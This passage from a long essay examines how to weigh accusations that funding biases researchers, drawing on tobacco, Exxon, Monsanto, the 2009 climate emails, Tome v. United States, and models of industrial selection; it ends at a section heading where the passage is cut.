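Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, complained that a book in which the statistician Peter Lee argued that passive smoking was no hazard did not disclose his consultancy for the tobacco industry. Lee had co-authored a 1986 study that put the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers married to smokers at 1.1 times that of other nonsmokers, which the *Times* of London reported as showing "no significant danger". But Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that the study had data on only 47 married nonsmokers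 with lung cancer. Its results were compatible with anything from half the risk to 2.4 times the risk. When Lee and his co-authors pooled all the published studies, they found an increase of about 30%. *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) calls this consistent with the two epidemiologists' own range of 20% to 50%, and it is very close to the 27% in the 2015 overview. Peto and Doll objected to the interpretation, because Lee and his co-authors had mentioned only the biases that could make passive smoking look worse than it was, though bias could run in either direction.

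In this case, Lee's employment was a fair reason to be wary of his interpretation, which was misleading. But his estimate was good, and a reader who rejected the paper because of who employed him would have lost it.

The 16 Cities Study shows that proving a particular funded paper wrong requires checking its analysis. The tobacco industry cited the study to argue that people breathe less smoke at work than at home, so workplace bans were unnecessary. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, traced it to the industry's campaign against regulation and also re-examined its data. The original analysis had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't, which would have been a mistake whoever had funded it. Once these were separated, as the same researchers explain in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007), the figures implied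 that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people living with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

A similar argument followed a 2003 paper by the epidemiologists James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat, who found little harm from passive smoking in data from the American Cancer Society. The society called it a tobacco industry study. Enstrom replies in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* that the industry had no part in conducting, writing or publishing the work, though he is an interested party and the 2003 paper listed an industry research center among its funders. The stronger objection was that the data included no group of people who had really avoided other people's smoke, so there was nothing to compare the exposed group with. If that is right, it would settle the matter whether or not Enstrom's account of the industry's role is accurate.

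### Whether the tie exists

All of this assumes that the accuser has the tie right, and errors are common in both directions.

Papers often fail to disclose conflicts of interest. Only about 7% of the Bt crop articles declared one, although the researchers found one in 40% of the articles they could classify. *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) examined 553 publications by ten authors who had all received tobacco money, directly or indirectly, and found the declarations fully accessible in only 61% of them. Even an accurate funding statement can leave out an author's industry ties. The November 2025 edition of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, Cochrane's review of vaping trials, includes a trial funded by a US government institute, but the trial's lead author had declared research support from Philip Morris International, Altria and the e-cigarette maker JUUL.

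Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who attributes much of recent warming to the sun, accepted more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests over a decade, the *New York Times* reported in February 2015. The report drew on documents that Greenpeace had obtained through a freedom of information request. At least 11 papers he had published since 2008 did not disclose this money, and in correspondence with his funders he had described some of his papers as "deliverables". Soon replied that he had followed the disclosure practices of his field as he understood them.

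A few days later Representative Raúl Grijalva, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, wrote to seven universities asking about the funding of seven academics. One was Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado who studied the cost of natural disasters. Grijalva cited Pielke's testimony to Congress that greenhouse gas emissions could not be blamed for the rising cost of disasters, and the fact that President Obama's science adviser had criticized it, but he did not identify any payment to Pielke.

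Pielke said he had never received money from any fossil-fuel company or interest, and nothing that emerged from the inquiry contradicted him. He also supported a carbon tax and accepted that people were warming the climate, and it would be odd for an oil company to pay for those views. Grijalva later conceded that his request for the academics' correspondence was an overreach. By then Pielke had said that attacks on him had led him to move his academic work away from climate.

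Soon's accusers had documents showing payments. Pielke's accusers started with a conclusion they disliked, which was similar in some respects to conclusions that fossil-fuel companies liked, and looked for money that might explain it. The association between funding and conclusions can tempt people to do this, because if most researchers with ties say X, someone who says X may seem likely to have a tie. How likely depends on how many people without a tie also say X. In the passive smoking reviews, 29 of the 39 authors who found no harm had a tie. In the Bt crop studies, 126 of the 249 favorable papers with a known status had no tie, so guessing a tie from a favorable result would have been wrong about half the time.

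### How listeners respond to a tie

Psychologists have tested how much a funding accusation affects people's judgment of a scientific claim. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students 12 scientific claims that they were unlikely to have views about, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six of the claims came alone and six came with an attack. One attack pointed to a flaw in the research, such as the lack of a control group in the foot powder study. Another said that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years. The other four alleged that he had fabricated the data in this study, that he had fabricated data in an earlier one, that his university had low standards, or that his peers thought him sloppy.

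The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers compared each rating of an attacked claim with the claim's average rating when it stood alone. A negative difference means that the attack made the claim less convincing. They then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the research | −0.63 | −0.57 |
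| Conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| University with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Reputation for sloppiness | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The researchers had expected attacks on the person to do less damage than attacks on the data. Instead, the consultancy did about as much damage as the missing control group or fraud. The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant in either experiment, so the larger effect of the consultancy among the adults may be due to chance. Attacks on the scientist's competence had no detectable effect, which is strange if people are estimating reliability, since a sloppy researcher is more likely to be wrong.

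The participants may have been reasonable. The reported average for one of the claims was 3.03 without the attack, so a shift of 0.59 would move it to 3.62, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. If people treated the consultant as a mouthpiece, they should have gone back to roughly neutral.

The study has several limits. The claims were deliberately unfamiliar, so participants had little besides the attack to base their judgment on, whereas most people already have opinions and a side when they encounter an argument about climate or AI. Nobody answered the accusations. Some participants may not have understood why a missing control group matters, which would make the attack on the data look weaker than it is, although the researchers cite work in which adolescents could spot such flaws unaided. Participants rated their attitudes but didn't have to act on them, though similar ratings had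 matched people's choices between drugs in an earlier study by largely the same team. Failing to find a difference between two attacks also doesn't prove that they are equally strong.

The experiments also didn't vary the size of the payment or the industry's record. People can take such details into account, as participants in the credit card experiments did when they learned the size of the adviser's bonus. But public accusations usually resemble the sentence about the foot powder, with a name and a payer but no information about how much researchers with that sort of tie differ from researchers without it. Listeners will therefore tend to apply much the same discount to every tie. That is too lenient for a tobacco consultant's review of passive smoking, which was worth almost nothing as evidence, and too harsh for a company-sponsored drug trial if they treat the sponsorship like a missing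 control group, since the measured ratio for such trials is about 1.3.

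## Internal documents that show a speaker knew better

A listener who knows only that a speaker has a tie can judge the speaker only by how people with similar ties usually behave. An organization's own files record what its people believed at the time. The test compares what they told the public with what they told each other about the same question at about the same date. If the two conflict, and the person who made the public claim held the private view, that person lied. None of the other four tests can prove this, because a view that changes after a grant arrives may be an honest change of mind, and a false claim may be a mistake.

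Accusers often skip one of these conditions. They compare a memo from one decade with an advertisement from another, or cite an engineer's worry as evidence against a chief executive who never heard of it. Opinions also change as evidence comes in, so a firm whose spokesman denied a danger in 1975 and whose scientists found it in 1980 hasn't contradicted itself.

When the conflict is real, it is evidence about the danger as well as about the speaker. In the earlier example, exposing the hired speaker only returned the listener to 50%, because the speaker would have said the profitable thing whether or not the product was dangerous. Suppose a lawsuit then uncovers a report in which the firm's own scientists conclude that its product is dangerous. If they would reach that conclusion 90% of the time about a dangerous product and 10% of the time about a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 9, and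 the listener's belief in the danger should rise to 90%. There is little reason to suspect that the scientists slanted their conclusion, because their employer would have preferred the opposite one.

### The cigarette companies

On January 4, 1954, the major US cigarette companies ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and that there was no proof smoking caused lung cancer. They also promised to pay for research into the question through the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Their executives had agreed on a joint response the month before, at meetings in the Plaza Hotel in New York.

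Eleven months before the Frank Statement advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for the company. He concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His survey makes the Frank Statement look bad but doesn't prove it was a lie, because a company could think the evidence favored a link and still say, accurately, that nobody had proved one.

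The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organized crime. The Department of Justice's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* argued that scientists had reached a consensus on lung cancer by the mid-1950s, but allowed that, at best, the companies could show that some of their statements before 1964 "may not have been literally false". The trial judge, Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, dated the consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. She nevertheless found that the companies had recognized the growing evidence internally before then, and that in the 1950s they began a joint campaign to deny a link they acknowledged in their own documents.

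The later denials are much harder to defend. These examples all come from the 2009 appeal ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), which drew them from Kessler's findings:

| Subject | Inside the company | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | In 1969 Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, gave the company's president, Joseph Cullman, information about the hazard | In 1971 Cullman denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants |
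| Cancer | Reynolds scientists called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later Reynolds called the connection between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
| Addiction | Executives, scientists and marketers at Philip Morris widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking, according to a former company scientist | Philip Morris's chief executive said cigarettes were addictive only if a similar attachment to Gummi Bears was |

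Cullman's interview is the clearest case because he contradicted information he had received two years earlier on the same question. The Reynolds case is weaker, because a chemist could accept that smoke contains carcinogens and still doubt that the dose causes disease. On its own, it would show a company minimizing what it knew. It becomes more damaging alongside the testimony of William Farone, a Philip Morris scientist for 18 years, who said he had never talked with a colleague there who denied that smoking caused disease. Jerry Whidby, another Philip Morris scientist, was still a paid consultant to the company when he testified that he had "never doubted" that smoking caused cancer and emphysema. He also knew that the company publicly said the opposite.

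Light cigarettes show why inside knowledge can matter. Smokers who switch to a low-tar brand tend to inhale more smoke to get their usual nicotine, which researchers call compensation. In 1978 a memo writer at British American Tobacco noted that most habitual smokers did this. According to Farone, the industry understood compensation better than outside scientists did, including the government's, and his supervisors at Philip Morris tried to keep the company from acknowledging it publicly. For a while, then, a smoker who relied on independent experts would still have missed something the companies knew.

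The most famous line in the files, "Doubt is our product", comes from a Brown & Williamson document that described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. A 1968 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, similarly told staff that the most important kind of story was one that cast doubt on the theory that smoking caused disease. These lines record a goal, although people quote them as confessions. A publicist who sincerely believed the evidence was weak would also want the public to doubt it. The lines do show that the companies were indifferent to what the research found, which is a good reason to ignore their statements. Showing that the companies knew those statements were false requires evidence like Wakeham's and Farone's.

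The Tobacco Institute made its own accusation in a 1972 press release on that year's Surgeon General's report. It said the country's number one health problem was the extent to which public health officials "may knowingly mislead the American public". It had no private documents from the officials to support this.

### Whose knowledge counts

Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. On appeal, the companies argued that she had never identified anyone who intended to deceive. They said she had pooled the knowledge of thousands of employees, compared it with the public statements, and inferred the company's intent from the discrepancy.

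The D.C. Circuit agreed that such pooling was legally doubtful. A corporation acts only through its employees, so a court deciding whether it meant to defraud anyone has to look at the state of mind of the people who made, ordered or approved the statement. But the judges held that Kessler had also applied this narrower standard and that the evidence met it. They said a court may infer intent when a company's research repeatedly reveals some fact, employees throughout the company acknowledge it in memos, and a chief executive or other senior official then publicly denies it. The court doesn't need proof that the official received any particular memo.

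Letters to senior executives gave the court some help in this case. In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer warned Cullman that a project the tobacco companies had jointly sponsored had concluded that exposure to cigarette smoke causes emphysema. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, wrote to its president that their basic position was open to the charge, and perhaps to a finding, that they were "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". Kloepfer may have been cautiously warning about legal risk, but the court read his letter as an admission.

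The judges also held that reckless disregard for the truth was enough. In ordinary speech a reckless speaker isn't quite a liar, since he may never have checked whether his claim is false. This affects how much to blame him but hardly affects what to believe, because his word is as unreliable as the hired speaker's.

Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong, so in 2009 the appeals judges found Kessler's conclusions reasonable without retrying the case. But she had heard almost nine months of live testimony, with the companies' lawyers contesting the evidence, which is a more thorough test than most accusations of lying for money get.

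### Exxon's projections

Critics of the oil company Exxon often say that it knew about global warming as the cigarette companies knew about cancer. The best-known evidence is a paper by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They collected every warming projection they could find from 1977 to 2003 in the company's internal documents and in journal articles by its scientists, converted the graphs into numbers, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. A good climate model can still give wrong temperatures if its emissions assumptions are wrong, so they ran a second comparison that adjusted for the difference between the assumed and actual buildup of greenhouse gases.

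Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of Exxon's warming projections proved accurate. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04, which matched what academic and government scientists were predicting. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000. In public, the company stressed uncertainty. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before.

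Exxon replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors and praised the diligence of its staff. That case concerned how Exxon accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, and the judge said it was a securities case, not a climate change case. The ruling therefore doesn't show what Raymond believed about the climate.

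Other objections are stronger. Much of this research was never secret. In a September 1982 letter, the Exxon research manager Roger Cohen wrote that a clear scientific consensus had emerged that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5. He also argued that Exxon had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish, and they did publish, in peer-reviewed journals. Some of the projections in the company's files came from outside models that its staff had only reproduced. And a projection that proved right in 2020 was still uncertain in 1982. The share of projections that proved accurate measures the skill of Exxon's scientists, but the test depends on how confident its executives were when they spoke.

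An earlier paper by Supran and Oreskes, from 2017, is closer to what the test requires because it directly compares private and public statements. They found that 80% of the internal documents they coded acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused, while 81% of the company's newspaper "advertorials" expressed doubt about it. Exxon objected that many of the advertorials came from Mobil, a separate company until the two merged in 1999, so the study compared one firm's files with another's advertisements. The objection was fair, and Supran and Oreskes later separated the firms and reported that each had misled the public on its own.

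The evidence that Exxon's public claims contradicted its own scientists' advice seems strong, but the evidence that a named executive said something he knew to be false is weaker than in Cullman's case. James Black, an Exxon scientist, told the company's management committee in July 1977 that there was general agreement that fossil fuels were the most likely way for humans to affect the climate. Raymond's speech came 20 years later, and he might have persuaded himself by then that the scientists were wrong. Cohen changed his mind in that direction after he retired, and said publicly that he had found the case for human-caused warming flimsy. People who quote his 1982 letter rarely mention this. It doesn't make his later view correct, but it shows how little an old memo can prove about what even its author believed decades later.

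### The Monsanto papers

Many GM crops tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, so disputes over the crops overlap with disputes over the chemical. After the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, thousands of people with lymphoma sued Monsanto. In 2017 their lawyers began releasing internal documents from the litigation.

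Some of the documents concerned a 2000 review in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, in which Williams, Kroes and Munro concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The review became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. In a 2015 email about a planned new paper, the Monsanto toxicologist William Heydens suggested saving money by having company staff write parts of it, while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He wrote that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

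The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to. The editor cited signs that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit as authors, possible undisclosed payments to the listed authors, and the review's reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies for its conclusions about cancer. Monsanto had denied ghostwriting the paper. Bayer, which bought the company in 2018, said the acknowledgments had disclosed Monsanto's help.

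If the editor's account is right, this was serious misconduct. Readers believed they were getting the judgment of three independent scientists, and they were partly getting the manufacturer's. The review should now count for roughly as much as Monsanto's own promotional material. But ghostwriting doesn't show that the hidden writer disbelieved the text, and Heydens could have thought every word of it was true. The retraction is therefore not proof of a cover-up, because hiding who wrote a review is different from hiding known risks. It also doesn't establish that glyphosate causes cancer.

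The line most often quoted against Monsanto comes from a 2003 email by another company toxicologist, Donna Farmer. She told a colleague, "you cannot say that Roundup is not a carcinogen", because the company had not done the necessary tests on the formulation. She added that the company *could* say this about glyphosate, the active ingredient, and could infer that there was no reason to believe Roundup would cause cancer. Quoted alone, the line sounds like private knowledge of a danger, but the complete email supports a narrower criticism, that Monsanto hadn't tested the full product as thoroughly as its active ingredient.

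A 1999 email from Heydens is probably more useful for judging a funding accusation. Monsanto had consulted the British geneticist James Parry, who recommended more tests of whether glyphosate damages DNA. Heydens wrote that the company wanted to "find/develop someone who is comfortable" with the existing results and influential with regulators. He thought Parry was not such a person, and that making him one would take a lot of time and money. This is selection, which a funder's staff rarely put in writing. If Monsanto then found such an expert, regulators would have learned very little from his favorable opinion, even if it was sincere.

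### The 2009 climate emails

Climate skeptics also used internal documents. In November 2009, a few weeks before a major UN climate summit, somebody copied more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and posted them online. Skeptics said the emails proved that climate scientists had faked the evidence of warming.

They relied most on a 1999 message in which the unit's director, Phil Jones, said he had used a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some records of tree-ring density, which researchers use to help estimate past temperatures. From about 1960 these records fell while thermometers showed warming. For a graph on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones had replaced the last few decades of tree-ring data with thermometer readings.

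We can apply the test by looking up what the same scientists were telling the public about tree rings at the time. Jones's colleague Keith Briffa had published a paper on the mismatch in *Nature* in 1998, the year before the email, so they weren't concealing it from other scientists. But readers of that cover had no way to know about it. Sir Muir Russell's inquiry, which the university commissioned, concluded in 2010 that the graph was misleading because it didn't explain the substitution. The inquiry did not consider combining the two kinds of data wrong in itself.

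In another email, from 2009, the American climate scientist Kevin Trenberth wrote that "we can't account for the lack of warming at the moment" and called this a travesty. He was repeating a complaint from an article he had published earlier that year, that scientists lacked the instruments to track where the planet's extra heat was going. The email looks like an admission that the warming had stopped, but his private and public views were the same, which is what the test should find when a speaker is honest.

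Several inquiries in Britain and the United States found no evidence that the scientists had fabricated or falsified data. The Russell inquiry said their "rigour and honesty" as scientists were not in doubt. It also criticized them, deservedly, for consistently failing to be open about their work. In 2008 Jones had asked a colleague to delete emails about a report by the UN's climate panel. Britain's information regulator said the university had not handled information requests as the law required, though by then it was too late to prosecute. Skeptics such as the writer Andrew Montford complained that the inquiries were too friendly to the university and had heard too little from its critics.

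Briffa's and Trenberth's papers are public, so even someone who accepts that complaint can check the central accusation without trusting the inquiries. The remaining criticism is that a group of scientists resisted scrutiny and produced a misleading graph, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat their work.

### Files nobody has opened

Before the mid-1990s the cigarette companies would have passed this test, since almost none of their files were public. In May 1994 an anonymous sender calling himself Mr. Butts mailed 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher in San Francisco. Lawsuits brought out far more. Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, credit whistleblowers and litigation with revealing what the industry knew about smoking, secondhand smoke and nicotine.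 In 1980, someone who accused the companies of lying would have been right but could have produced very little evidence.

The absence of a damning document is stronger evidence of honesty if someone has searched for one. Suppose a dishonest organization has an 80% chance of leaving a document that a full search would find, and an honest one has none to find. A listener who starts with a 50% probability of dishonesty should lower it to 17% after a full search finds nothing. If nobody has searched, and a dishonest organization has only a 2% chance of a leak, the absence of a leak should lower the probability only to 49.5%.

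Even a court-ordered search can miss documents. Eleven Philip Morris executives and officers broke the court's order to preserve documents, according to the Department of Justice, and the judge fined the company $2.75 million and barred the eleven from testifying. Tobacco companies also withheld papers, claiming legal privilege and confidentiality. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, a study of company files on less harmful tobacco products, lists draft presentations and draft reactions among the papers its authors couldn't see. They also caution that the written record alone can't prove that the companies' efforts changed the Institute's report. People who have seen what litigation did to the cigarette companies may also write less down.

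Organisations also differ in how likely their internal documents are to become public. Injured customers sued the tobacco firms, and British law required the University of East Anglia to answer requests for information. A private foundation, a family office or a young company may never face a lawsuit or an information request. So if one side in a dispute has many embarrassing emails in public and the other has none, a listener should find out how many times each has been sued or hacked before comparing their honesty. The side with more public emails also gives its opponents more text to quote out of context.

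## Positions held before the money arrived

Accusers can rarely read a speaker's private letters, but anyone can look up what the speaker said in public before the payments began. The payments can't have caused an opinion the speaker already held. Courts reason the same way about witnesses, and a US Supreme Court case shows how far that reasoning extends.

### The rule in *Tome v. United States*

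When a lawyer accuses a witness of making up a story, the other side may reply that the witness told the same story earlier. Courts once allowed any earlier statement that matched the testimony. Judges later began to exclude such statements unless the witness had made them before the motive to lie arose, a change that *Clinging to History* (Jones 1995) dates to an English robbery case of 1783, *The King v. Parker*. In 1995 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the Federal Rules of Evidence, enacted in 1975, kept this limit.

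According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, Matthew Tome and his wife divorced in 1988, and their young daughter lived mainly with him. While staying with her mother in the summer of 1990, she said he had sexually abused her. Tome's lawyers argued that the accusation was invented so that she wouldn't have to go back to him. The girl was six at the trial and struggled with some of the questions. The prosecutors called six witnesses, who repeated what she had told them while she was living with her mother. The jury convicted Tome and an appeals court upheld the verdict, but the Supreme Court reversed it five to four.

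Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion depended on the rule's purpose for admitting earlier statements, which is to rebut a charge of "recent fabrication or improper influence or motive". Tome's lawyers had implied that the girl accused her father because she wanted to live with her mother, and she already had that wish when she spoke to the six witnesses. Kennedy called a statement made before the motive arose "a square rebuttal" of such a charge, but he thought these later ones shed very little light on it. People can repeat a false story as easily as a true one. Jones quotes an older ruling about a person who invents a story, tells a dozen neighbors and then calls them all as corroboration. A paid expert can do much the same by repeating a claim in a dozen newspaper articles and then citing them as support.

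Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a later statement can sometimes rebut the charge too. He imagined someone with a reason to lie for an acquaintance who knows that only the truth will save his own child's life. A statement might also be spontaneous, or date from a time when the motive was much weaker than it became at trial. Breyer wanted judges to weigh these circumstances, though he conceded that most later statements would prove little. At the oral argument, recorded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matthew Wayne Tome, Petitioner v. United States* (1994), one justice made the related point that if the girl told her story before her mother had a chance to coach her, that is evidence against coaching, even if she already wanted to live with her mother.

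Breyer's approach seems better for judging a funding accusation. Kennedy was deciding what a jury could hear, and he accepted that later statements might have some force. A newspaper reader can give such a statement partial weight. Suppose a researcher took a $500 speaking fee from a company in 2010, defended its product in 2012 and joined its payroll in 2015. Her 2012 defense came after the fee, but $500 is a poor explanation for it.

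Neither opinion settled whether the girl was telling the truth. Kennedy wrote that the rule was meant to rebut an alleged motive, not to bolster the story. Similarly, a scientist's long record can clear her of a motive without showing that she is right.

### What the date can show

If 60% of honest speakers would have a record of making the claim years before any payment, but only 15% of hired ones would, an honest speaker is four times as likely as a hired one to have such a record. In the earlier example, that ratio raised belief in the claim from 62% to 73%.

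This assumes that the funder didn't help bring the speaker to the listener's attention. A trade association that picked her because of her old articles didn't buy her opinion, but if she had disagreed, it would have found someone else to say the same thing.

The test is also weaker for scientific opinion than for eyewitness testimony, because a witness's account of an event should stay the same, while a scientist's opinion should change when the evidence does. A grant can't have caused a view that came before it, but it can make the view harder to give up.

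### Two skeptics with tobacco money

Clarence Cook Little was a geneticist who had studied the inheritance of cancer in mice since before the First World War. According to *Clarence Cook Little*, a page on the corporate-influence wiki SourceWatch, he ran what is now the American Cancer Society from 1929 to 1945, and heredity was the point of his life's work. When the Tobacco Industry Research Committee made him its scientific director in 1954, he had been on record for decades as believing that heredity was central to cancer, so the cigarette companies can't have bought that belief.

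But they were paying him to say something slightly different. A person can think that heredity matters a great deal in cancer and also that smoking causes it. In a 1944 book on cancer for lay readers, Little wrote that there was no definite evidence linking tobacco to lung cancer. He added that it seemed unwise to keep filling the lungs with smoke particles, which he expected to cause some irritation. In 1955, a year after the committee hired him, an interviewer on Edward R. Murrow's television program asked him whether anyone had identified a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little said that nobody had, either in cigarettes or in any product of smoking.

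Between the two statements, the evidence against cigarettes had grown stronger. The first large studies of smokers appeared in 1950, and in a 1953 experiment cigarette tar produced tumors on the skin of mice. By 1957, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a study group that included members of Little's old cancer society had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". So his position on heredity passes the test, but his position on cigarettes became more favorable to them after the money arrived, while most of his colleagues were becoming more worried. This looks like bias or worse. He might have hardened in the same way without being paid, because he was defending his life's work, but the salary gave him another reason to.

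Little also became a funder. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (1960), an address to a county cancer association in Rochester, New York, he said that he and his scientific board had been responsible for about $3.5 million in research grants over six years. Research on other causes of cancer can be good science and still suit a cigarette company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) uses the term "industrial distraction" for real and even important research that misleads about a product's harms by pointing to other causes.

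R. A. Fisher, probably the most influential statistician of the twentieth century, is a harder case. He objected to the case against smoking in letters to the *British Medical Journal* in 1957. In *Nature* the next year, he suggested that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, and cited evidence that identical twins resemble each other in their smoking habits more than fraternal twins do. He was also a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which British companies had set up in 1956. Accounts of the controversy usually mention the consultancy without saying when it began, and the dates are so close that we would need to know the month to tell whether his objections came first.

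Fisher's more general views are much easier to date. He was a geneticist with a lifelong interest in human heredity, and since the 1920s he had taught that researchers should randomize their experiments, which nobody could do with smoking. Someone who knew his work in 1950 could have guessed which side he would take. That is evidence against the companies having bought his opinion, but it also makes him the kind of person they would look for.

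### How a funder can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some cardiologists expected these drugs to save lives because irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks. In the late 1970s, researchers disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

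The companies worked with Morganroth and Winkle, and chose Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there called counting deaths "unreasonably expensive". Over the next few years, counting heartbeats became the usual way to evaluate the drugs, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' chances of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

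Morganroth would have passed the prior-position test, because he advocated the same method in 1978 and in 1986. Holman and Bruner stress that he was not a hack, and that many of the researchers with company funding helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Winkle's case is more troubling for the test. When he noticed possible deadly side effects and started testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. If funders drop researchers who change their minds, those who keep their funding will all have consistent records.

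Readers might still suspect that the money influenced these researchers without their noticing. To remove that possibility, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which it can't happen:

1. Twenty researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding it is better, because patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it.
2. Each researcher's methods shift the measured success rates by a random amount, so to some of them the drug looks better.
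3. In every round, each researcher tests whichever option she currently thinks is better. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
4. Some researchers run more trials than others, between 50 and 100 per round at the start.
5. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy her.
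6. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug's success rate look high enough, for example above 48%.

The money lets some researchers do more of what they were already doing, without changing anyone's methods. Their colleagues then see more results that favor the drug, and more newcomers learn the methods that produced those results.

This can work quickly. As a rough example, suppose each of the twenty researchers runs 75 trials a round, and five of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. Those five run a quarter of the trials, so a newcomer has a 25% chance of learning their methods. If the company pays each of the five for another 100 trials, they run 875 of 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to 44%. A newcomer who learns those methods then qualifies for company money too.

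In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made them less likely still. Company money had no effect when everyone used the same methods, because the company had no differences in method to select for. Holman and Bruner also added a public agency that supported the most productive researchers. The company's money had made its favorites more productive, so the agency funded them as well and the field did worse. In the arithmetic above, an agency that funded another 100 trials for each researcher running more than 75 would raise the five researchers' share to 55%. The agency helped when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

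Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows from the start whose methods will favor it, which is impossible for a real company. In their own simulation, the company doesn't know this at first and learns by funding researchers and seeing what they find. They expected this to weaken the effect, but the company could still disrupt the consensus, and if methods varied enough, it could push the field to the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chose researchers at random made this harder for the company.

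The result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the simulated scientists learn only from funded studies, so a company that is the only funder controls all the evidence. Both models show that selection can mislead an honest field, but not how often it does. The better option in Holman and Bruner's model is also only five points better, and a larger difference would presumably be harder for a funder to hide.

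A funder can also publicize favorable studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that publicity and industrial selection reinforce each other, since selection gives publicists more favorable results to choose from.

The US sugar industry, like Monsanto, put in writing what it was looking for. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) quotes a 1950 report in which the industry's research foundation said it aimed to control tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". From 1967 the industry helped to fund a British project on a tooth-decay vaccine and an enzyme to break up plaque. Its leader, Bertram Cohen, asked a newspaper why people should be denied the pleasure of sweet things. He may well have held that view before he received any money from confectioners.

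Government research moved in the same direction. In October 1969 the sugar foundation convened a panel that included eight of the nine members of the committee that set research priorities for a US program against tooth decay. The program's 1971 call for research applications incorporated 78% of the foundation's submission and left out research that could have harmed the industry. Kearns and colleagues relied on a single collection of industry papers and could not interview the people involved, so they can't say what the committee would have done without the foundation.

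### Folta, Benbrook and Yach

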